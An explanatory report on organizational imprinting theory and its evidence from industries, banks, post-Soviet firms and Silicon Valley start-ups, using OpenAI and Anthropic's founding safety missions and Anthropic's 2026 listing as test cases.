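# Organizational Imprinting: Whether Founding Conditions Shape Later Conduct, with OpenAI and Anthropic as Test Cases

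## What does it mean for an organization to be imprinted at its founding?

Organizational imprinting is the process by which an organization, in a short formative period, takes on features of its surroundings that persist after those surroundings change. Such a feature, called an imprint, may be a structure, a routine, a belief or a hiring rule. Sociologists and management scholars use the idea to explain why organizations that began in the same years often still resemble one another decades later. Much of their work concerns founding, when an organization has few habits of its own and has to take its people, money and ways of working from what is available around it.

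Company executives also claim that their companies were shaped at their founding, usually without citing the theory. Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Before ringing the opening bell, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that "an obsession with safety and public benefit" had been "built into Anthropic's DNA from the start", according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). He added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure.

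OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dates from 2015 and its rival Anthropic from 2021, according to Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic's IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI's*. All seven of Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI. They left to build a company that put safety more clearly first, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Each company claims a safety mission, meaning a founding commitment to develop advanced AI only in ways that avoid serious harm, even at commercial cost.

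Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public benefit and the interests of those the company affects. Directors have considerable freedom to decide how much weight each gets. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and moved its business into a public benefit corporation in 2025. Few public benefit corporations trade on a stock exchange, and the Los Angeles Times noted that those few are far smaller than Anthropic. There is little evidence of how directors of such a company act when public shareholders want higher profits.

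Amodei's remark is true as a claim about imprinting only if Anthropic was unusually concerned with safety for an AI developer in 2021, and if that concern has survived changes in the company's circumstances because of how the company began. If Anthropic still acted safely only because safety helps it sell its products, the remark would describe its conduct accurately, but its founding would not explain that conduct.

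The word "DNA" doesn't quite fit imprinting, because an animal has its DNA from conception but acquires an imprint after birth, through exposure to something outside itself.

### From goslings to organizations

The young of some species follow their parents very soon after birth or hatching, as people have known since antiquity. They also learn what their parents are like, so that they can tell a familiar animal from a strange one. The review *Filial Imprinting* explains that biologists call this learning filial imprinting. The name came from the Austrian zoologist Konrad Lorenz. The obituary *Konrad Lorenz, 1903–1989* describes his classic experiment, in which he divided the eggs of a greylag goose into two groups. The mother hatched one group, and those goslings followed her. The other group hatched in an incubator, saw Lorenz first, and followed him. When he put all the goslings in a box,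 away from both himself and the goose, and then released them, each group headed for the figure it had met first. Lorenz published his theory in 1935, and an English summary, *The Companion in the Bird's World*, appeared in 1937.

Lorenz held that imprinting was irreversible and happened only in a brief critical period, two claims that matter for the later history of the idea. To illustrate the critical period, *Back to basics*, a paper on what theories of human attachment owe to Lorenz, describes ducklings that reliably follow an object if they meet it between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, but not if they meet it earlier or later.

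Imprinting turned out to be less rigid in its timing and less permanent than Lorenz thought. Simply Psychology's *Konrad Lorenz* describes how a flexible "sensitive period" replaced his rigid window, and cites experiments from 1966 and 1976 in which chicks and ducklings partly reversed their early attachments. The review *Visual Imprinting in Birds* reports that the sensitive period usually lasts several days but varies widely, and that imprinting can itself end the period, because an animal that has come to prefer the familiar avoids anything new. Something similar plausibly happens in companies. A firm whose first ten employees share an outlook will tend to hire an eleventh who shares it, and so brings in fewer people who might change it.

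The idea of imprinting entered the study of organizations in 1965, when the American sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe published an essay on how societies shape the organizations founded in them. Later writers applied the term "imprinting" to his argument, though he did not use it himself. *Social structure and organizations* (2000), a reprint of the essay, uses "social structure" to mean any stable characteristic of the society outside the organization, including its laws, institutions and population. It defines an organization as a set of stable social relations that people deliberately create to pursue specific goals continuously. This definition includes a political party but not a campaign committee for one candidate.

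Stinchcombe argued that the organizations people can invent at a given time depend on the social technology then available, meaning the known and workable ways of arranging people and tasks. When a form becomes possible and suits some purpose well, people found organizations of that form, and its basic structure then stays fairly stable. The summary of a partial reprint, *Social structure and the founding of organizations* (2010), uses urban construction as its example. Specialized crafts, subcontractors for each craft, craft unions and a contract between builder and customer all took shape in European cities before the industrial revolution. These arrangements needed dense settlement, guild-like training outside the family, courts that would enforce contracts, and wage laborers free to move between employers. Agrarian societies normally lacked these conditions. The construction industry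 kept its craft form long after factories had changed how people made most other things.

Stinchcombe also considered who controlled the resources that a new organization needed and what kind of labor it could hire. Talking About Organizations' guide to the essay, *Social Structure & Organizations*, points out that because these conditions vary so much, his account is not deterministic. The conditions make some forms likely at some times. He supported his account by comparing whole industries, while most later researchers have studied individual firms.

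### What counts as an imprint

Christopher Marquis and András Tilcsik defined imprinting more precisely in *Imprinting: Toward a Multilevel Theory* (2013). In their definition, an organization goes through a brief sensitive period when it is unusually open to outside influence, it comes to reflect its environment during that period, and the characteristics it acquires persist even when the environment later changes.

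Founding is the main sensitive period, though a merger or a stock market listing may open another. A company of six can decide in an afternoon that any engineer may block a product release. In a company of five thousand, managers, contracts and customers depend on the existing rule, and changing it may take a year. The division of Stinchcombe's builders into crafts shows the stamp of the environment, because it reflected the guild-like training of the cities where they worked. To illustrate persistence, suppose that a newspaper sets its deadline at two in the morning because a morning train carries every copy. The deadline is an imprint if it stays at two after readers have moved to their phones, but not if the newspaper still depends on the train.

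Imprints can come from the environment, the founders' beliefs or the organization's early structures. The environment includes what investors will fund, what the law permits and which skilled people are looking for work. Bryant (2014) summarizes earlier research in which founders' values pass into a new venture's culture and norms, partly through repeated feedback that embeds the founding team's outlook. Early structures are the positions and rules that founders set up, such as who can dismiss a director, and they can remain after the founders have left and the original reasons no longer apply.

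Distinguishing these sources is useful because their imprints fail in different ways. A belief may disappear when the people who hold it leave, or become a minority view as the company hires. A structure stays until someone with the necessary votes removes it, but it may go unused. Amodei's claim is mostly about a belief. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reported that, in his message on the day of the listing, he said the founders had started from the conviction that powerful AI should benefit humankind. The public benefit corporation is a structure that might protect such a belief. The line between belief and environment is not sharp, because founders' convictions come from the environments they have been in, in this case partly from OpenAI.

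Imprinting resembles path dependence, in which early steps make later steps in the same direction more likely. A standard illustration of path dependence is an urn with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it along with another of the same color. The share of red balls eventually settles somewhere between none and all, and every value is equally likely at the start. Early draws affect the result most, even though the rule is the same for every draw, and knowing the starting conditions does not help to predict the result. Imprinting is more like an urn that someone fills once, with the colors available in the environment at the time, and then mostly leaves alone. An observer who knows the environment can predict the initial contents, which persist without any process that reinforces them. Real companies often show both patterns, as when a founder's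 hiring rule brings in people who then defend the rule.

A cohort effect is a statistical pattern in which organizations from one period differ on average from those of another. Imprinting would produce such a pattern, but so would selection. If only frugal companies survive a recession, the survivors from that year will be frugal because the others failed. Imprinting can also produce differences within a cohort, between two companies of the same age with different founders. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic cannot establish a cohort effect, because the comparison includes only one company from 2015 and one from 2021.

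The claim that history matters is so loose that it is hard to imagine what would count against it. A claim of imprinting is easier to prove wrong because it specifies a period, a source and a feature, and implies that the feature will outlast the conditions that produced it. Researchers have not always been this specific. Johnson (2007), in *What is organizational imprinting?*, a study of the founding of the Paris Opera, remarked that scholars often cite the hypothesis but understand it poorly. *What's Past Is Prologue* (2015), a review of 119 imprinting studies, argued that theory and evidence had become so fragmented that the sources and mechanisms of imprinting were unclear. The hypothesis is also more modest than its popular versions. As *Historicizing Imprinting* states it, distinctive features from the founding endure "in some cases" through growth, new management and entry into new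 markets.

### Why founding structures persist

Stinchcombe offered three reasons why a structure might outlive the conditions of its founding. It may still be the most efficient one for its purpose. Tradition, vested interests and ideology may preserve it. Or the organization may face so little competition that it can survive without being better than the alternatives. More than one reason can apply at once. Stinchcombe thought that the craft form of construction had lasted partly because it suited building and partly because of tradition and vested interests.

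When a mission is under commercial pressure, only persistence through tradition, vested interest and ideology matters much, because efficiency explains why a company keeps a profitable mission. In late 2025 Amodei argued that Anthropic's commercial success follows from its aim of building safe AI, because business customers want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). At the listing he hoped that the success of a safety-obsessed company would start a "race to the top" among AI developers, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*. If he is right, a company with no founding mission would do much of the same safety work for the money. Someone who cares only about safe conduct might prefer this, since a profitable habit takes less willpower to maintain. But safety work done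 for profit is not evidence that the founding shaped the company, and it gives no assurance about what the company will do when safety would hurt sales.

Restraint under weak competition is similarly hard to interpret. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software. Stavros Gadinis, a business law specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the founders and the trustees who help choose the company's directors had made the delay easier. He added that they felt ahead of their rivals at the time. A company with a comfortable lead risks little by waiting, so the Mythos decision does not show whether Anthropic would wait with a competitor a month behind.

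Tradition, vested interest and ideology can preserve a practice that is no longer profitable, even when competitors are close, but they don't necessarily favor the organization's mission. NPR reported that Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion at the time of the listing. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School said that such stakes could influence how the staff approach decisions about safety. Many of these employees joined because they cared about safety, but their financial interest may not support their tradition of caution.

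### Three tests of persistence

Three tests can help distinguish a mission that has persisted from one that a company only remembers. They are whether the mission survives in the organization's wording, in its governance structure, and in its conduct when following the mission requires a sacrifice. This report uses the tests to compare OpenAI and Anthropic, but they are not established in the research on imprinting.

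Wording is the weakest test of imprinting because it is so easy to pass. A company can repeat its founding mission statement while doing the opposite, and it has reason to, since the statement helps with recruits, customers and governments. Mission statements are also vague enough to fit many kinds of conduct. Matuschak's *Anthropic AI* quotes Anthropic's funding announcement of May 2021, which described research toward "more capable, general, and reliable AI systems" and deploying them to people's benefit. In a later statement on American leadership in AI, Amodei described the mission as ensuring that AI benefits everyone. Martin Cid Magazine gives the company's stated public benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term good. These statements are compatible with one another, and none of them identifies anything the company must refuse to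 do.

The 2021 sentence also falls well short of "an obsession with safety". This is weak evidence against Amodei, because a funding announcement is written for investors. In a 2022 conversation that Matuschak also quotes, he described the founders' earlier bet at OpenAI as "scaling plus safety". But the difference does show why a chief executive's recollection in 2026 cannot replace documents from the founding. Changes in wording are more informative than continuity, because somebody had to decide on them. Mint's *As Anthropic IPO debuts, founders see AI accelerating medical breakthroughs, transforming lives* reports that a coalition of researchers and industry figures accused Anthropic of retreating from its commitments after it revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the development and release of its models to safeguards.

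Governance structure is harder to fake because changing it takes votes and legal filings, which leave a dated record. The test is who can overrule whom in a dispute about safety, and who can abolish the body that makes the final decision. A structure can pass this test and still have no effect if the people in charge of it never use their powers.

The strongest test of imprinting is whether an organization serves its mission when doing so means giving up money, speed or market position that it could have had. Stinchcombe's reasons for persistence can be told apart in these cases, because the mission is no longer profitable and competitors are ready to profit from the organization's restraint. Tallarita gave NPR the example of a company deciding whether to delay an advanced model that is ready for release so that it can run a couple of months of extra safety tests. But outsiders seldom know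 what the company would otherwise have done. It may have delayed a release because the product was unfinished, or turned down a contract that it expected to lose. A refusal is better evidence when outsiders can see what the company gave up, for instance when a rival takes the business.

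## Do founding environments leave marks that last for decades?

Researchers have found traces of founding environments decades later in the workforces of whole industries, in the ties between company boards and in the skills of individual firms. The most convincing evidence comes from organizations that began at about the same time under different conditions.

### Old industries and old cities

Stinchcombe compared American industries by the era in which their typical form of organization arose. Some, such as farming and construction, were older than the factory. Others dated from the early nineteenth century, the railroad age or, like air transport, modern times. He used mid-twentieth-century census figures to see who worked in each. In the industries older than the factory, owners and their unpaid relatives still did much of the work, while later industries used little family labor. Industries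 from the railroad age onward had more clerks among their administrative staff, and the most recent had more professionals among the people in authority. An industry's workforce around 1950 therefore reflected the ways of organizing that people knew when the industry began, in some cases more than a century earlier.

This comparison is weak evidence about any single firm. A building company founded in 1949 counted as part of an old industry, although the company itself was founded long after factories appeared. It presumably took its craft structure from the builders around it. The type of work may also explain part of the pattern, since a family can run a farm more easily than an airline.

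Christopher Marquis studied a similar persistence in American cities in *The Pressure of the Past* (2003). Two companies have a board tie when they share a director, and Marquis examined how local these ties were. Before air travel, a director from across the country might have spent days on a train to attend a meeting, so companies had good reason to choose local people. Marquis found that long after flying had become routine, cities whose corporate networks formed before air travel still had more locally focused board ties than cities whose networks formed later.

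Here the network carried the imprint, so a young company in an old city could take on the local pattern by asking its bankers and neighbors to suggest directors. Marquis's later essay, *Theorizing Historical Processes*, lists travel technology, regulation and economic conditions as features of an environment that can leave an imprint, and networks and industries among the things that can carry one.

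Old cities differ from new ones in other ways, though. They may have long-established families and social clubs that bring the same directors together, which could be how the old pattern survives. They may also have more companies that would want local directors in any period, such as regional utilities. In that case, the companies' present business would explain the local ties, rather than the date the network formed.

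### Banks that learned to manage at a distance

American banking allows a sharper comparison, because states regulated banks differently in the same years. Before 1978 a bank could do business only in its own state. Some states let banks open branches anywhere within their borders, some restricted them to a single office, and others had rules in between. Deregulation in 1978 allowed banks to buy other banks across state lines. In *Acquisitions as exaptation* (2010), Marquis and Zhi Huang studied whether the branching rules in force when a bank was founded affected how it responded to this change.

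The sample covered about 25,000 banks from 1978 to 2001, with more than 200,000 observations, according to a summary by HKUST (2011), a university in Hong Kong. Banks founded in states that allowed statewide branching were over 43 percent more likely to acquire other banks after deregulation. This is a relative difference, so if 20 in every 1,000 of the other banks made an acquisition in a given year, about 29 in every 1,000 of these banks would.

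Marquis and Huang attributed the difference to what a bank has to learn to run many branches. Bank of America, based in San Francisco, set up early branches in Los Angeles. It managed them from a distance by building a network of auditors, requiring regular reports, and adopting a common system for sorting checks and standard management procedures. A bank with such a system could later fit a newly purchased bank into it, instead of having to invent the system while absorbing the purchase, as a bank that had run only one office would.

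Other founding conditions affected acquisitions in ways that fit this account. Banks from states with poor roads and few cities made fewer acquisitions, as one would expect if they had managed fewer distant branches. So did banks from states where people distrusted large organizations. Marquis and Huang measured this distrust by the number of farms per person, membership in the Grange (a farmers' movement), and votes for Progressive candidates who campaigned against big banks.

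However, a state that was rural in 1920 may still have been fairly rural in 1990, so its banks might have made few acquisitions because of conditions in 1990 rather than those at their founding. An earlier paper by Marquis, in *The Dynamics of Organizational Imprinting*, controlled for contemporary conditions, and banks founded in richer states, and in states that permitted branching, were still more likely to acquire other firms.

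The "exaptation" in Marquis and Huang's title is a biological term for a feature that developed for one use and later served another. Feathers are the usual example, since they probably kept animals warm before they were used for flight. The term matters for imprinting because evidence of a feature's present use is not evidence of its origin, or the reverse. In 1995, an expanding bank's auditors might have brought a new purchase into line using a system that came from a branching law. A visitor could have wrongly concluded that the bank had designed the system for acquisitions, and a researcher who looked only for continued branch-building would have missed this effect of the law.

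The bank study also shows that an imprint need not make an organization rigid. Banks with the branching imprint were better prepared for deregulation than banks without it, because a skill they already had happened to suit the new conditions.

Allowing an imprint to appear in new behavior makes the theory harder to refute, because an ingenious historian could trace almost anything a company does to something in its early years. Marquis and Huang attributed later behavior to "deep and unobservable intra-organizational capabilities", in a passage that HKUST quotes. They observed laws and acquisitions, and inferred the skills that connected them. Their claim is still testable because the branching law was on the public record long before the acquisitions, and it favored a specific skill that should have made acquisitions easier.

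It is harder to rule out practice as the explanation. A bank founded in a branching state in 1920 might have run branches for 58 years before deregulation. It could have learned to manage them over those decades, with its founding years mattering no more than any others. Comparing banks within a state that changed its law would help to settle this. Suppose a state restricted banks to one office until 1940 and then allowed branches. If banks founded there in 1930 were at least as likely as those founded in 1950 to make acquisitions in 1985, practice would explain their behavior better than founding. If the older banks were less likely to make them, despite having had ten more years to branch, that would be good evidence of an imprint.

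### Lithuanian firms after socialism

An old way of working can also become a handicap. Kriauciunas and Kale (2006), in *The Impact of Socialist Imprinting and Search on Resource Change*, studied Lithuanian firms founded under Soviet rule. The state had set their output and guaranteed buyers, so managers had little reason to worry about cost or quality. From about 1990, the firms had to compete for customers.

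Kriauciunas and Kale started with a business newspaper's lists of the country's largest companies in 1998 and 1999. Of the 470 companies listed, 195 were founded in 1986 or earlier, and 67 of those completed a survey between November 2000 and May 2001. Ten of the 67 were founded before Soviet rule, but the researchers kept them in the sample, reasoning that war and nationalization had imprinted them again.

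Managers described the first change their firm had made after 1990 in each of six areas: quality assurance, training, wages, marketing, technology and products. This produced 303 observations, up to six per firm. For each change, managers rated from 1 to 5 how well it had served five goals suited to a market economy, such as satisfying customers. The researchers added the five ratings into a success score with a maximum of 25. The average score was about 16.

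They couldn't measure the imprint at the founding, so they inferred it from managers' reasons for each change. A change scored high on what they called market imprinting if better quality, higher productivity and lower costs had mattered little, and high on institutional imprinting if the firm had acted to satisfy the law, its management structure, its employees or a union.

Each additional point of market imprinting was associated with a success score about 1.8 points lower, after controlling for size, exports, industry and the area of change. Institutional imprinting had no statistically significant effect. Kriauciunas and Kale suggested that this was because markets had changed quickly after 1990 while laws and labor institutions had changed slowly, so a firm's old habits in dealing with the law and unions did it less harm.

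Some firms modified the imprint by bringing in knowledge from elsewhere. In about 18 percent of cases, the firm had a contract to receive help from a company in a long-standing market economy in Western Europe or North America. These changes tended to go better, and market imprinting did them less harm. The estimates imply Western help removed more than half of the penalty. Help from companies in other formerly socialist countries brought no such benefit. Kriauciunas and Kale concluded that the stereotype of socialist firms as carrying a "lifetime liability" needed rethinking. But firms chose whether to seek Western help, and those that did may already have been more willing to change.

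Western help was associated with less successful change where institutional imprinting was high, although the statistical evidence was weak. The researchers thought market methods could not take hold where the surrounding institutions did not yet support them.

The Lithuanian results are much weaker evidence about founding than they first appear. Each firm reported both its reasons for a change and how well the change succeeded, often through the same manager. A firm that revised its wages to satisfy a union could have done exactly what it intended and still scored badly, because the success score counted things like brand awareness. When a manager skipped some of the items in a set, the researchers entered the lowest rating, reasoning that managers skipped items that were not very important. Skipping a reason therefore raised the market imprinting score, and skipping a goal lowered the success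 score. Managers who left many items blank would by themselves have produced some of the negative relationship between the two scores.

The average market imprinting score was also near the bottom of its scale, so most managers said that quality, cost and productivity had mattered. When the researchers split the sample by size, the effect held among the larger firms but was not statistically significant among the smaller ones. Every firm in the sample had operated under socialism. Without firms founded after 1990 for comparison, as Kriauciunas and Kale acknowledged, the study cannot show how much of the difficulty came from a socialist founding and how much any company would have faced.

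They did cite one comparison across the two systems, Kogut and Zander's study of the optics maker Zeiss, which the division of Germany had split into an eastern and a western company. The two companies approached customers and markets very differently but had similar technical abilities. An environment may therefore affect some parts of a company much more than others. Later work suggests that the pattern extends beyond Lithuania. Shinkle and Kriauciunas (2012), in *The impact of current and founding institutions on strength of competitive aspirations*, found that founding institutions tempered how firms in Central Europe adapted to their current ones.

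### Age, founding date and calendar year

Many claims about imprinting rest on comparing organizations founded in different eras, but the organizations from earlier eras are also older, so the effects of founding conditions are hard to separate from the effects of age. American semiconductor firms are an example. In the 1950s and 1960s their largest customer was the Department of Defense, which paid their costs plus a margin, and this encouraged them to experiment. Firms from that period put great emphasis on research, according to work by Boeker that Kriauciunas and Kale summarize. When commercial customers became the main buyers, price mattered more and firms turned toward efficient manufacturing. If the older firms still do more research decades later, the founding environment may be the reason, but a long-established firm may also be able to afford more research regardless of what its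 first customers wanted.

Suppose a researcher records the share of staff who work in research at two firms, one founded in 1960 and the other in 1980.

| Founding year | In 2000 | In 2010 | In 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 16% (age 40) | 16% (age 50) | 16% (age 60) |
| 1980 | 12% (age 20) | 12% (age 30) | 12% (age 40) |

The obvious explanation is that each firm kept the research share typical of its founding era, which fell by two percentage points per decade. But the same pattern could arise without imprinting if a firm's research share rose by two points with each decade of age, while growing price competition lowered every firm's share by two points each calendar decade. For a firm that survived from 2000 to 2010, the two changes would cancel and its share would stay the same. The 1980 firm would still always be four points behind the 1960 firm, because it is always 20 years younger.

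Both readings fit every figure in the table, and both would still fit after another ten years of data, because a firm's age equals the calendar year minus its founding year. Two firms therefore cannot differ in only one of these three numbers, and a statistical model cannot vary the founding year while holding age and calendar year constant.

This limit applies to steady trends, and sudden breaks are easier to interpret. If firms founded between 1958 and 1962 did far more research than those founded just before or just after, a gradual effect of age could not account for it. Researchers can also assume that one of the three has no effect, but the result then depends on something they cannot test with the data.

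Marquis and Huang largely avoided the problem by studying a condition of founding instead of its date. Suppose two banks opened in 1920, one in a state that allowed branches and one in a state that did not. If both are observed in 1985, their age, founding year and calendar year are the same, so none of these can explain why one buys more banks than the other. Another difference between the states still could, which is why the controls for present conditions matter.

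Kriauciunas and Kale also avoided relying on dates. Their imprinting scores could differ between a single firm's wage system and its marketing, even though the firm has only one age and founding year. However, their estimates combined these differences within firms with differences between firms, and the drawback of their finer measure was that they took it long after founding.

The studies of industries and cities are less able to separate the effects of founding conditions from those of age. A corporate network that formed before air travel is also old, and local ties may accumulate with time in any city. To rule this out, a researcher would need old networks in places where distance had never been an obstacle, or new ones in places that had no air service.

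### The organizations that disappeared

Even a perfect comparison of existing organizations leaves out those that have closed. This can produce survivorship bias, making founding structures seem more persistent than they are. Suppose 100 firms start with the same structure and 50 later change it. Forty of those 50 fail, compared with 10 of the 50 that keep the structure. A researcher who studies only the survivors would find that 40 of 50, or 80 percent, have their original structure, although half of all the firms changed theirs.

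Founding conditions would still matter in this example, because they would determine which structure the surviving firms had. But it would be wrong to conclude that firms rarely change, or that a firm would keep its structure even if it could survive the risk of changing it.

The bank study handled part of this problem by including banks that existed at any time between 1978 and 2001, whether or not they were still open at the end. This mattered because acquisitions remove banks from the record. The data work out to an average of about eight observations per bank over those 24 years. If each observation covers one bank in one year, most banks were present for only part of the period.

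The study could not include banks that had closed before 1978, and thousands of American banks failed in the 1930s. In states with a single-office rule, the Depression may have eliminated mostly the more adventurous banks, while branch networks helped adventurous banks elsewhere survive. The banks left in single-office states by 1978 would then be unusually cautious, and they would make fewer acquisitions even if no bank had learned anything from its branches. The branching law would still be the ultimate cause, but it would have worked by affecting which banks survived.

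Leaving organizations out of a sample can also hide an imprint. The Lithuanian sample included only firms that were among the country's largest at the end of the 1990s. Firms that could not adapt had probably shrunk or closed by then. If socialist habits had hurt those firms most, a study of the largest firms would understate the damage.

The ideal study would follow every organization from its founding, including those that failed, and measure the same feature before and after its environment changed. The records needed for this are rare, especially for skills and habits, which people seldom write down at the time.

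Good records would also help to separate imprinting from path dependence. Marquis expects an imprint's influence to stay stable or decline over time, while a path-dependent process grows in influence. He also notes that an imprint can start such a process. A bank that buys one competitor learns how to buy the next, so a small advantage from its earlier experience with branching could grow into a large one after 1978. A single figure for the whole period, such as 43 percent, cannot show whether the gap was widening.

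### From skills to values

The persistence of board ties, craft structures and branch management is only indirect evidence about whether moral commitments last. Banks had a reason to keep their skill at managing distant offices, because losing it would have cost them money, but a company might make more money by dropping a promise to limit its own growth.

The institutional scores in the Lithuanian study come closest to measuring values, because they covered the demands of employees and unions, which under socialism had emphasized equal treatment and secure jobs. But the scores recorded how far such demands had prompted a change, not whether managers still believed in equality or what they would have given up for it.

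Research on China offers somewhat closer evidence. In work with Kunyuan Qiao, Marquis describes Chinese entrepreneurs whose communist ideology affected their business strategies. He also cites Raynard, Lounsbury and Greenwood (2013) for the claim that many Chinese firms bear a socialist imprint that emphasizes devotion to the country and leads them to distribute more of their profits to society. This costs the firms money, but the Communist Party still governs China and can reward companies that show such devotion, so their generosity may be as much a response to present conditions as a legacy of their founding.

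## Do founders' beliefs and early structures persist?

Founders' ideas about how to run a company often last only a few years, but some of the structures they set up last longer. The most detailed evidence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, a study of young technology firms in Silicon Valley that James Baron and Michael Hannan started in 1994. With M. Diane Burton and others, they interviewed founders and chief executives about how they meant to employ people, then followed the firms through public records until June 2001.

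The Stanford researchers asked founders what happened inside their firms, rather than inferring it from laws and census figures as in the studies of banks and industries. All the firms were in one region and one broad sector, so they competed for much the same workers in the same years. Firms had to have at least ten employees and be no more than about ten years old to enter the study, and the typical firm was six years old at the first visit. Founders were therefore recalling ideas from years earlier. The sample also excluded start-ups that had already failed, which leaves the study open to survivorship bias.

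### Five ways of employing people

The interviewers asked founders whether they had started with a blueprint, a model of how the organization should work that covered whom to hire, what would bind employees to the firm and how to control their work. Baron, Burton and Hannan (1996) reported in *The Road Taken* that, at the first 100 firms, roughly two-thirds of the founders could describe some kind of blueprint and almost half had a very clear one. Others denied having any, including one who said that a company had to succeed first and create its own model afterwards.

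The founders' answers differed on three dimensions. The first, which the researchers called "attachment", was what attracts employees and keeps them at the firm. Some founders wanted a family-like bond, labeled "love". Others relied on challenging work and expected people to be loyal to a project rather than to the company. A few saw employment as simply an exchange of labor for money.

The second dimension was selection. Founders looked for people who had the skills for an immediate task, had long-term potential, or would fit in with their colleagues. The third was control. Founders could rely on peers and a shared culture, trust the standards professionals bring with them, write formal procedures, or supervise staff directly.

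These options allow 36 combinations, but many firms clustered in a few of them, and the researchers eventually named five blueprints. The table gives each blueprint's share of firms at founding. *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006) gives the exact matches. The last column, from *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001), also includes firms that differed from a single blueprint on only one dimension.

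| Blueprint | Attachment | Selection | Control | Exact matches, 156 firms | With near matches, 153 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Challenging work | Skills | Peers and culture | 31% | 33% |
| Star | Challenging work | Potential | Professional standards | 8% | 10% |
| Commitment | Love | Fit | Peers and culture | 7% | 14% |
| Bureaucracy | Challenging work | Skills | Formal procedures | 5% | 6% |
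| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct oversight | 3% | 7% |
| None of the five | | | | 45% | 31% |

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Commitment Counts* gives the same shares as the column of exact matches for a sample of 167 firms.

The categories are less clear-cut than the table suggests. Nearly half of the firms matched none of them exactly. When a founder's answer was unclear, the coders defaulted to challenging work, skills and peer control. Together these make up the engineering blueprint, so some of its popularity comes from this rule. In 1996 the researchers used only four types, including a "factory" model that they later replaced with bureaucracy and autocracy. At that time they counted 16 founders among the first 100 firms who fit the commitment model on all three dimensions. Ten years later they counted 11 in a larger sample that included most of the same firms, so they had probably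 reclassified some of them.

### What changed and what stayed

At the first visit, the interviewers also asked each firm's chief executive about its current blueprint. Hannan and colleagues report that the founder and the chief executive had the same type of blueprint in 60 percent of the 156 firms, but also that 49 percent of the firms had changed their blueprint. Both figures can be correct if some firms moved from one combination outside the five named types to another, because they would have changed their blueprint but stayed in the category "none of the five". About half of the firms had therefore altered at least one dimension, typically within six years.

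Of the 86 firms that began with one of the five named blueprints, 46 (53 percent) still had it. The commitment blueprint survived in 7 of 11 firms, the engineering blueprint in 25 of 49 and the star blueprint in 6 of 13. Bureaucracy spread the most, from 8 firms to 26. Twelve of those 26 had begun with the engineering blueprint and none with the commitment blueprint.

Blueprints changed much more often where the founder no longer ran the firm. Among firms that supplied data on staff turnover, Baron and colleagues found that 57 percent of those still run by a founder had not changed on any dimension, compared with 23 percent of those run by someone else. Founders' beliefs may persist mainly while the founders remain in charge. But in a founder-led firm, the same person could have described both the original blueprint and the current one, and people tend to remember their past views as closer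 to their present ones than they were. Investors may also have replaced some founders because they wanted the firm to work differently.

Administrative staffing gives better evidence that the effects of a founder's beliefs can outlast the beliefs themselves. *Building the iron cage* (Baron, 1999) reports that firms with bureaucratic founders later developed more management and administration than otherwise similar firms, particularly those with commitment-model founders. Firms with a higher proportion of women in their first year later bureaucratized less. The founder's blueprint predicted how much administration a firm had at the time of the interviews, but the current chief executive's did not. A firm might therefore have a large administrative staff because of its founder's beliefs, even if its current chief executive does not share them.

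Baron and colleagues also used this result to defend their interviews. If people had adjusted their stories to fit the company at the time of the interview, the current chief executives' answers should have matched the staffing better than the founders' memories did. This is a good argument, although smaller distortions are still possible. The result alone also doesn't show that the founder's model kept its influence after the founder had gone, because the comparison mixed firms that had replaced their founder with firms that hadn't. According to course slides from MIT Sloan's *Designing and Leading the Entrepreneurial Organization*, a founder was still chief executive in 55 percent of the firms in 1996.

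Individual jobs can carry an imprint too. In *Leaving a Legacy* (2007), Burton and Christine Beckman argued that the first person to hold a position shapes what colleagues expect of later holders. Successors whose backgrounds differed from the first holder's tended to leave sooner. For example, if a start-up's first head of marketing is an engineer who spends half the week with the product team, colleagues may come to think that this is what a head of marketing does. A successor trained in advertising could then disappoint them despite being good at marketing.

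In *Founding the Future* (2008), Beckman and Burton then followed founding teams until their firms went public. The founders' work experience and the positions they first created predicted the backgrounds of later managers and the positions the firm later had. Teams with narrow experience had trouble adding expertise they lacked. People who have never worked in finance, for example, may not know that they need a finance chief or how to recognize a good one.

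### Who leaves when the blueprint changes

A blueprint is partly a promise to the people who join, so someone who took a job for the autonomy may feel cheated when managers introduce timesheets. Baron and colleagues tested whether changing the blueprint drove people out, using annual turnover rates from 101 firms for 1991 to 1995. On average, about 13 percent of employees left each year.

The researchers analyzed the square root of the turnover rate, because a few firms had very high rates. For the 93 firms with usable blueprints, their simplest estimate was:

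square root of annual turnover (%) = 2.594 + 0.660 × number of dimensions changed

The researchers interpreted this to mean that a firm that had changed all three dimensions would have turnover 3.9 percentage points higher than a firm that had changed none. But they got this number by squaring the difference between the two square roots, when they should have squared each root before subtracting. The equation gives turnover of about 6.7 percent for an unchanged firm and 20.9 percent for one changed on all three, a gap of about 14 points. The estimated relationship remained about as strong when they controlled for age, size, industry, venture capital and changes of chief executive.

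Replacing the chief executive was also associated with higher turnover, but the association shrank and lost statistical significance once Baron and colleagues accounted for blueprint change. Employees seem to have minded the change in how the firm treated them more than the change of boss. There was also a hint that turnover rose more when the original chief executive stayed and changed the blueprint than when a newcomer changed it. The researchers suggested that employees saw the first case as a broken understanding, because the person who had set the terms was changing them.

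Long-serving employees appear to have left in the greatest numbers. For each dimension changed, the share of staff with five years or more at the firm was about 4.6 percentage points lower, and the share with six months or less was about 5 points higher. Baron and colleagues inferred this pattern of departures from who remained, because they had no records of who left. If they are right, changing a blueprint also removes the people most likely to remember and defend it, which makes the change harder to undo.

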